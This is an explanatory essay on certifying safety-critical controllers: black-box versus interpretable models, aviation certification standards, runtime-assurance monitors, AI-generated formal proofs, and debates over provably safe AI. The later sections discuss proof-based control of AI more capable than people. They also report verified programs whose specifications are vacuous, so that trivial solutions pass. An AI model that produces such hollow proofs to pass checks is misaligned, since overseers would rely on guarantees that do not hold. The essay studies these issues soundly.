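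In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should not prefer a less accurate model because they can understand it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without fully knowing why it works. Doctors have also adopted harmful treatments because a convincing theory supported them. London concludes that careful tests of whether a treatment or model works can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

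In 2020, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton imagined a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90 per cent cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80 per cent cure rate. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

Rudin and her colleagues reply in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that the choice disappears once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon. That is a good reason to try to build one, but it does not help a patient who has to choose before one exists. Rudin's proposed rule would allow the black box in that case, because it prohibits black boxes only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She and London therefore disagree mainly about how often the black box is clearly better, and less about what to do when it is.

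Rudin's other answer is that a black box's measured accuracy may not last. In one study she cites, a network that looked for pneumonia in X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. A model that relies on clues unrelated to the patient's lungs can fail when a hospital changes its equipment. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have revealed the problem.

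This answer also shows a weakness in the comparison with drugs. A randomised trial compares the health of patients given a drug with that of similar patients who were not, whereas most model studies only compare predictions with old records. The pneumonia model could pass that test and still harm patients with asthma once doctors acted on its predictions. London's argument supports a black box that has passed a trial of its effects on patients, but a high score on past data is much weaker evidence than such a trial.

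### Average accuracy and rare failures

These studies count ordinary mistakes across many cases, and most of their measures don't reflect how much harm each mistake does. Suppose two braking controllers each face a million situations. The first is wrong in 10,000 of them, always by braking too early for a distant car. The second is wrong in 1,000, always by failing to brake for a car less than 10 m away. The second is more accurate, 99.9 per cent against 99 per cent, but far more dangerous.

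The datasets are also too small to measure very rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A model with a perfect score on 100,000 cases could still make about three dangerous mistakes in every 100,000.

A controller's mistakes can also build on each other. A wrong turn puts an aircraft in a new position from which the controller has to act again, whereas a wrong prediction about one borrower doesn't change the next application. A judge or doctor can also overrule a score, but an automatic braking system may have to act before the driver can react.

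Rudin found that simple models lose little accuracy on structured data, but this does not reliably carry over to control. The inputs to the simulated HalfCheetah robot are meaningful quantities, yet Ringer and Tokic's tree did much worse than the network it copied. Even a tree with near-perfect rewards may be unsafe. One such tree, for the cart-pole task, failed from 12 of 100 million starting states.

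Reading a model can reveal faults that don't show up in its average performance. Researchers discovered the asthma pattern by reading a rule, and Ashok and colleagues traced a bug in their cruise-control design after reading a decision tree with two leaves. But a reader can miss a fault, and the additive models that match boosted trees in accuracy can have thousands of components to check.

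## What certification asks of each kind of model

Before a controller can be used in flight, its manufacturer has to give the regulator evidence that it works safely. The manufacturer can follow the rules for ordinary software if the controller is a lookup table calculated from a model of the world or a decision tree that engineers wrote by hand. A neural network or a tree learned from data needs further evidence about the data and training that produced it.

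### Ordinary software under DO-178C

DO-178C is the standard that aviation regulators accept for airborne software. It gives software a level from A to E, depending on the worst harm a failure could cause. Level A is for failures that could cause a fatal crash, level C for those that significantly reduce safety margins, and level E for those with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level C 62 and level D 26.

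Much of the evidence links requirements, code and tests. For traceability, engineers record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it, and they must justify or remove any code that serves none. They derive the tests from the requirements, including values on either side of each limit, such as 9.9 m and 10.1 m for the 10 m braking rule. They then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code those tests ran. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's result.

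Testing every leaf works well for a small tree. The toy braking tree becomes a few nested "if" statements, which five tests cover, one for each leaf. An untested leaf shows up as a gap in coverage. dtControl's exact aircraft tree would need at least 456,929 tests, so a program would have to generate them.

Coverage reveals much less about a table. The lookup code has few branches, and tests could run all of it while reading only a handful of entries. DO-178C therefore has separate objectives for "parameter data items", files that software reads and engineers can replace without changing the program. The applicant has to show that the file is correct and complete, and has to verify every element in it. For ACAS X, the published standards supply the table, so a manufacturer mainly has to show that its equipment stores and uses the right values. The standards' developers had to establish whether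 those values give good advice.

Full coverage of a network is easy to reach but is weak evidence that the network is correct. In the faulty toy network, which has 9.8 in place of 10, one test at 0 m and 0 m/s and another at 35 m and 10 m/s run both branches of both units and produce both actions. The network obeys the 10 m rule in both tests but still fails to brake at 9.9 m and 0 m/s. Testers could find this fault by testing just below 10 m, since that limit is in the requirement, but a trained network has many boundaries that aren't in any requirement.

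An engineer can check whether "brake" is the right entry in a lookup table at 10 m and 0 m/s, but a single neural network weight has no right value to check against, even if the weights are called a data file. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning, identifies this as a gap in current certification, because training produces the detailed design and engineers can't trace it directly to what the function is for.

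### When a tree counts as machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classes a model as machine learning if it is learned from data, however simple it is. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines machine learning as "algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data" and lists regression analysis as an example. A regression can be a single straight-line formula, so even a small, readable decision tree must count if it is fitted to data, and it therefore carries the same duties as a neural network.

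By the same definition, the ACAS X table is not machine learning, because a program calculated it from a model that people wrote. A table of scores that a program learned by trial and error in a simulator would count as machine learning.

Exact conversion is a harder case. dtControl uses a tree-learning algorithm, but an engineer can compare the finished tree with the proven table at every entry. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, accepts that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An applicant could argue on that basis that the tree is a compressed table. A tree that imitates a network, as in VIPER, has no proven table to compare it with.

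Engineers could also write each leaf of a learned tree as a requirement and treat the result as ordinary software. DO-178C allows "derived" requirements, which don't follow directly from higher-level ones, but the applicant has to explain why they exist and pass them to the safety assessment. This is feasible for a cart-pole tree with six leaves, but the applicant would still need a better reason for a threshold of 4.87 m/s than its fit to the data.

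### European learning assurance

EASA calls the extra evidence learning assurance. The agency set out the objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, non-binding guidance published in March 2024. It also notes there that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to return to AI based on explicit logic and knowledge.

Binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without answers. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that it would apply the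 general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI.

**Data.** The applicant first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions the model has to handle. For the braking controller, this might be distances of 0 to 40 m and closing speeds of 0 to 20 m/s on a dry road. The data have to represent the whole domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps remain, and suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking how much data each contains. If each input is split into ten ranges, the braking controller's two inputs give 100 boxes, and the seven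 inputs of the ACAS Xu turn table give ten million.

**Generalization.** Objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training data. One standard bound from statistics applies to any model that takes *b* bits to write down. If the *n* training examples are independent and typical of real use, then with 95 per cent confidence the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most

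√((*b* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*)

A small ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, or 416,000 bits. Limiting the excess of its true error rate over its training error rate to one percentage point takes about 1.4 billion examples. A tree with five leaves and two inputs takes about 140 bits, so it can meet the same requirement with 500,000 examples, about a three-thousandth as many. One percentage point is still far too much for a safety-critical function, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many examples.

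**Stability and robustness.** The applicant has to show that the model behaves stably throughout its domain and copes with adverse conditions, including unusual combinations of inputs. A verifier can quickly check the effect of measurement errors on a single tree, and usually on a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, but it may be unable to do so for a larger network.

EASA has separate objectives for the trained model and for the inference model, which is the version that runs on the aircraft. When deploying a neural network, developers may store its weights with fewer digits or use a different software library, and either change can alter a close decision. A tree's decisions depend only on comparisons with thresholds, so the engineer mainly has to confirm that the thresholds and inputs kept their values.

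| Evidence | Calculated table | Learned tree | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct behaviour | Check every entry and the lookup code | Check every leaf | Test, and prove properties with a verifier |
| Structural coverage | Says little about the entries | Shows which leaves the tests reached | Easy to reach, says little |
| Training data | None | Must represent the whole domain | Must represent the whole domain |
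| Generalization bound | None | Feasible for a small tree | Usually too loose to be useful |
| Deployed version | Confirm that the stored values match | Confirm thresholds and number format | Repeat tests, and account for rounding |

MLEAP, a two-year research project, looked for practical ways to meet these objectives, on a budget that EASA puts at €1.475 million. That figure is not an estimate of what one applicant would pay. The number of objectives in DO-178C doesn't measure the work involved either, because a single objective can cover a decision tree with five leaves or a lookup table with millions of entries.

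### An industry standard that stops at level C

The draft standard ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, is meant to give manufacturers an agreed way to develop systems with machine learning. In August 2025, the responsible working group was going through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The group's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still a draft on 2 October.

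The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. A decision tree trained to copy labelled examples could therefore qualify, but not the trees that Vos and Verwer trained directly by reinforcement learning, even if they had the same leaves. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second edition.

The draft also excludes any function above level C. A wrong advisory from ACAS X could contribute to a mid-air collision, so a safety assessment would probably assign its advisory logic a higher level. If so, a manufacturer could not use the first edition to certify a network in place of the table, however good the evidence. The same limit would apply to a learned tree, but a manufacturer can develop a calculated table under DO-178C at any level.

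According to a blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's June 2026 draft could lower certification requirements by one level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The case for applying this reduction to the final ACAS Xu networks would be weak, because their collision rate in simulation was about the same as the lookup table's.

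### A grading scheme for other industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing safety standards can be applied. Class I technology can follow those standards as they are. For Class II, the standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods for achieving them. For Class III, no such set of properties and methods is known. The report also grades uses of AI, from making safety decisions automatically to having no effect on safety. ISO and IEC began work on a fuller specification, TS 22440, to follow the report.

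By these definitions, a small decision tree that an engineer can check leaf by leaf would probably belong in Class I, even if a program learned it from data. A small neural network with a few physical inputs might be in Class II, because exact verifiers can supply some of the missing evidence. The ISO/IEC scheme therefore favors models that are easy to check, whereas EASA's definition of machine learning depends on how the developer obtained the model.

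### Whether a Safety Net meets the objectives by construction

A Safety Net pairs a neural network with stored corrections for every grid point where the network's output differs from a reference table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* maps this design to eleven EASA objectives and concludes that the design satisfies them by construction. The DLR researchers give most weight to LM-04 (generalization), LM-10 (checking the trained model against its requirements) and IMP-11 (the same check on the deployed model).

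For LM-04, the argument is sound within its limits. A developer who has compared every grid point with the table doesn't need a statistical estimate of errors on unseen cases, because rounding leaves no unseen cases within the domain and the generalization gap is exactly zero. However, the June 2026 draft splits LM-04 into two parts, setting a bound before testing and checking it afterwards. The DLR researchers argue that the Safety Net meets the second part, but they acknowledge that statistical bounds are still too loose to meet the first for large networks.

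Whether a model meets LM-10 depends on the requirement. The researchers require the output to match the table at every grid point, and the comparison proves that it does. The comparison can't reveal a mistake in the table, because they treat the table as correct. A Safety Net built on the ACAS Xa table would pass even though Jeannin and colleagues found dangerous advice in that table. The applicant needs separate evidence that the table is safe, as it would if it used the table alone.

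The match also holds only at the grid points, because between them the Safety Net rounds while ACAS X interpolates, a difference the researchers describe as deliberate. If the requirement is to behave like the complete ACAS X system, matching the table's best actions is not enough.

For IMP-11, the developer must repeat the comparison with the program and processor the aircraft will use. This is feasible. At the speeds measured on a workstation, running every grid point one at a time would take about 43 seconds for HCAS and 28 minutes for VCAS. On a computer 100 times slower, VCAS would take about two days.

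The claims about stability and robustness need more care. A complete sweep records the output at every grid point, but correct outputs can still change abruptly between neighbouring points, so someone has to examine those changes. The researchers also rely on range checks and the surrounding system to handle inputs outside the domain. The eleven objectives cover only the model's performance and verification, so data management, security and human factors need separate evidence.

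The researchers point out that even a network that was always wrong would remain certifiable, because the store would then hold the entire table. The assurance therefore comes from the table and the exhaustive comparison, and the network only saves memory. To save that memory, the applicant has to justify the network under draft rules, as well as the table, the store and the lookup code under existing ones. A plain table of best actions needs only the existing rules.

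## When exact verification should restrict the choice of model

A developer who could certify either a table or a network still has to decide which is safer. Rudin would ban black boxes where an interpretable model is equally accurate, but that rule doesn't cover cases where the network appears more accurate. Even then, a slightly less accurate model with a proof may be safer if an error can kill people and tests can put only a loose limit on how often the network fails.

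### A better test result but a higher limit

Suppose a carmaker has two automatic braking controllers, and a failure is a crash that better braking would have prevented. One controller is a lookup table. The carmaker's engineers model the car and the traffic, using the table's grid points as the model's states. They work backwards from a crash, much as the ACAS X designers do to fill their tables, and calculate that the table fails in 20 of every million close encounters with another car, mostly because its coarse grid makes it brake late. This figure is exact within the model because the table gives one known action in every state.

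The other controller is a network too large for an exact verifier. Testers run it through 100,000 independent simulated encounters without a failure, whereas the table would have failed about twice. But with 95 per cent confidence, the network's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/100,000, or 30 per million, so the carmaker can't rule out that it is worse than the table.

More tests would lower the limit. How many the network needs depends on how often it fails along the way:

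| Failures during testing | Tests needed to bring the limit down to 20 per million | Failure rate in those tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 150,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 237,000 | 4.2 per million |
| 2 | 315,000 | 6.3 per million |
| 5 | 526,000 | 9.5 per million |

If the carmaker goes by the limit, it will choose the network over the table only once testing passes these numbers. A network whose true failure rate is 5 per million, a quarter of the table's, has only a 47 per cent chance of getting through 150,000 tests without a failure. The safer the verified model is, the more testing it takes to justify replacing it. To replace a table that fails once in a billion encounters, the network would need three billion tests without a failure.

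### Limits and expected harm

Going by the limit is cautious, but it can lead to more deaths. If the carmaker's cars have ten million close encounters a year and the network's true rate is 5 per million, choosing the table means 200 crashes a year instead of 50. A best guess would also be lower than the limit. A statistician who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would, after 100,000 tests without a failure, expect a rate of about 10 per million, and by that estimate the network is the better choice.

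The case for the table therefore has to rest on what the tests may have missed. Suppose the network might have a hidden fault that raises its failure rate on real roads to 1,000 per million, and that without the fault its rate is 5. A fault that common would have appeared in 100,000 representative tests, so it can only concern situations that the simulator leaves out, such as a new type of vehicle. If *p* is the probability of the fault, the expected failure rate per million is

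5(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*

This equals the table's 20 when *p* is about 1.5 per cent. A carmaker should choose the table only if it thinks such a fault is more likely than that. If the worst plausible fault would raise the rate only to 30 per million, *p* would have to exceed 60 per cent for the table to be better. The choice depends much more on how bad a hidden fault could be than on the network's average in tests.

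For collision avoidance, 1.5 per cent is not too high an estimate. Bak and Tran's backward search found that aircraft using the ACAS Xu networks could collide at speeds where their random simulations had found no collisions. A hidden fault also affects every car with the same network, so a change in traffic can lead to many crashes before anyone identifies the cause.

A proof can sometimes lower the network's limit without more tests. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision. As in Julian and Kochenderfer's HCAS proof, a verifier finds every action that the network could take in each cell of states. The calculation then works backwards from a collision, always assuming the worst of those actions and the worst cell that each random outcome could lead to.

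Suppose the network brakes in most of a cell but carries on in one corner, and the chance of a crash is 0.1 per cent after braking and 4 per cent after carrying on. The method assigns 4 per cent to the whole cell. Splitting the cell confines the higher figure to the corner, so the program keeps splitting cells with more than one possible action until they reach a minimum size. The HCAS proof dealt only with whether a collision was possible, so an analysis of that kind can reject a controller because of an extremely unlikely collision.

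If this method gave the braking network a limit of 15 per million, the carmaker could choose the network over the table at once. The argument rules out any model that is too hard to verify for the task, which may not include networks as small as those in ACAS Xu.

### Where the argument breaks down

A table removes uncertainty about what the controller will do, but its estimated rate of 20 failures per million also depends on a model of traffic. If real drivers brake harder than the model assumes, the true rate might be 60 per million, and checking the table would not reveal this. The network's tests would be affected by the same mistake if the simulator made the same assumption.

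The specification also has to cover the relevant dangers. A braking table that takes only the distance and closing speed of the car ahead can't respond to a child who runs out between parked cars, and no proof about the table would cover that case. Detecting the child would take a camera and a neural network to interpret the images, so the carmaker could no longer prove how the whole system behaves. Exact verification is therefore no reason to prefer a table for such a task.

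Finally, the simpler model must not cause more harm in other ways. Suppose the table's coarse boundaries make it brake hard unnecessarily in 2 per cent of encounters, and one in 500 of those stops causes a rear-end crash. That adds 40 crashes per million encounters, bringing the total to 60, twice the network's limit. The network would then be the better choice even for a cautious carmaker, unless it also braked unnecessarily or the extra crashes were much less serious than the ones the table prevents.

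Ruling out neural networks can also leave a dangerous job to people. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone meant to inspect underground mines so that inspectors don't have to enter hazardous areas. If only an unverified network could fly such a drone well enough, the fair comparison would be between the risk of using the network and the risk of sending in inspectors.

### Letting a simple controller take over

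Developers can sometimes keep the network and still prove that the system is safe. In runtime assurance, the network controls the system while a simple monitor checks how close the system is to danger. If it gets too close, the monitor hands control to a simple backup controller. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup but not the network.

In the braking example, the backup applies full braking, which decelerates the car at 8 m/s². The monitor checks the distance and closing speed every 0.1 seconds. It has to take over while the backup can still prevent a crash, even if the network does the worst thing it can before the next check. Suppose the worst it can do is accelerate at 3 m/s². From a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car would come 2.0 m closer and reach 20.3 m/s by the next check. Stopping from there takes 20.3² / (2 × 8) = 25.8 m, so the monitor must take over when the gap falls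 below 27.8 m.

If the starting gap is safe, the car ahead keeps a constant speed and the sensors are accurate, this rule prevents every crash, whatever the network does. The network can therefore be any size and can use a camera, as long as the monitor gets its two measurements from another sensor.

Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the approach in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, using a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi. They added several different monitors and used formal methods to generate critical parts of the supervising software. The system stayed safe even when the network had defects.

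Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft can stop. In flight it can't, so a backup for collision avoidance would itself have to be a verified collision-avoidance system. If that backup were the full ACAS Xu table, the network would no longer save any memory. Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions might be a smaller alternative for vertical advice. A monitor could use their inequalities to reject a dangerous advisory when a safe one exists, but it couldn't help when no advisory is safe.

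The backup also has to take over early enough. Kresse and colleagues point out that blocking actions that lead directly to an unsafe state is not enough, because the mistake may have happened many steps earlier. For example, a car can be going too fast to stop while it is still well short of an obstacle. The monitor therefore needs a complete set of the states from which an unsafe state is unavoidable. Computing that set exactly can take too long, and for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can do it in every case.

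Engineers can instead use a larger set that is easier to calculate, but the backup then takes over more often. Suppose the braking controller must also be safe on a wet road, where the brakes slow the car by only 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the monitor would have to trigger the backup at 43.2 m. The toy controller's range ends at 40 m, so the backup would brake as soon as the car ahead came into range, and the network could never improve on the backup's braking.

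Monitors also depend on requirements that hold outside the laboratory. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for it, such as choosing the best grasping point and avoiding collisions. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose, but in the experiments, requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not fit the limits of the physical hardware.

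### Code that AI writes together with its proof

The argument for tables and trees rests on the assumption that proofs about more complicated software take a lot of work. In 2026, AI greatly reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

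The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that software converted these tests into formal specifications. A fuzz test checks only the inputs it tries, while the specification requires that the library not crash on any input up to a set size. Claude then had to prove that the library met this requirement.

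The proofs cover 239 starting points for fuzz tests and all inputs under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each starting point, Claude proved that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

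Nobody could read a proof that long, but a program can check it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. Users still have to trust the checker, the specification and the model of the computer. Most neural network verifiers don't yet produce proofs that can be checked this way.

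Proving properties of the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Anthropic's proofs are for a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a comparatively simple processor design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported an end-to-end proof about a complete Linux program on x86, which is much harder to model but far more widely used.

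These results don't yet show that AI can write safe controllers. A program that never applies the brakes would pass the kind of specification used for the 123 libraries as long as the software didn't crash, even though the car would hit the one ahead. A controller needs a specification of which action is right, and often a closed-loop proof that includes a model of the car. It must also respond within a fixed time, which a proof that the program eventually finishes doesn't establish.

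Even on simple tasks, a program with a proof can fail because it lacks a good specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude write solutions to short programming exercises in a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 per cent stated no requirement that the result had to meet, and 1.9 per cent had a requirement that referred to the separate specification.

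Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only that the answer be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes, although the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7. They also built a system that required every proof to refer to the specification. Between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of exercises.

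For security software, people may be able to write good specifications with AI's help. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the program library behind the messaging app Signal. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then worked on the proofs without that guidance. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

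Proofs that take little effort to produce are likely to help controllers first with the code around a table, such as the interpolation or a runtime monitor. AI might also write rule-based controllers that are too long to verify by hand but perform as well as a neural network. If it can, developers would no longer have to choose between a small model they can verify and a better one they can't. The projects described here covered software libraries, a messaging protocol and a Linux program, so for controllers this is still a conjecture.

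### Whether general-purpose AI can be made provable

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to AI systems that can do almost any task. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is more capable than people. Checking a proof doesn't take great intelligence, even though finding one may, so people could use a program from an AI they distrust if it came with a valid proof. They also suggest using AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that meets a specification.

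Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) tried such a conversion in *Opening the AI Black Box*. Their program turned small trained networks into readable code for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Each task had an exact definition from the start, so nobody had to discover what it required. A network that converses or recognises pictures is far larger, and much of what it has learned may not reduce to a short program.

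*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In the toy braking controller, the corresponding parts are a formula for how the car slows down, a rule against collisions and a closed-loop proof. The proof may show that harm is sufficiently unlikely rather than impossible, so the world model can include chance.

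Progress in 2026 supports part of this programme. AI can now produce very long proofs about real software, and a small program can check them. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, observe in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions.

Critics think provable general-purpose AI fails at this bottleneck. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof concerns a model made of symbols, and that for most of the threats people fear from AI, nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to support a strong guarantee. Wayne (2026), who teaches the specification language TLA+, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify", and rejects the idea that such methods will solve all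 the problems of AI-written software.

A rule such as "at most one traffic light is ever green" is easy to write in TLA+, but "never help anyone build a weapon" is hard to specify because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and does next. Compliance with a ban on all answers about chemistry would be provable, but the ban would also stop the system from helping students and doctors.

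Supporters can reply that a useful guarantee doesn't have to cover everything an AI does. People could let a powerful but unverified general-purpose AI design a controller or write a program, and accept only results that come with a proof. This answer is persuasive for tasks where people can state what they want, which includes much of the software that AI now writes. It doesn't help with open-ended advice, or with an AI agent that acts directly in the world, unless every action must pass its own check.

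Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI can make writing specifications as easy as it has made writing proofs. In the Signal project, an AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, which is encouraging, but cryptographers had already spent decades defining what a secure messaging protocol must guarantee. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm for a general-purpose assistant, and if an AI proposed one, people would still have to decide whether it was right.
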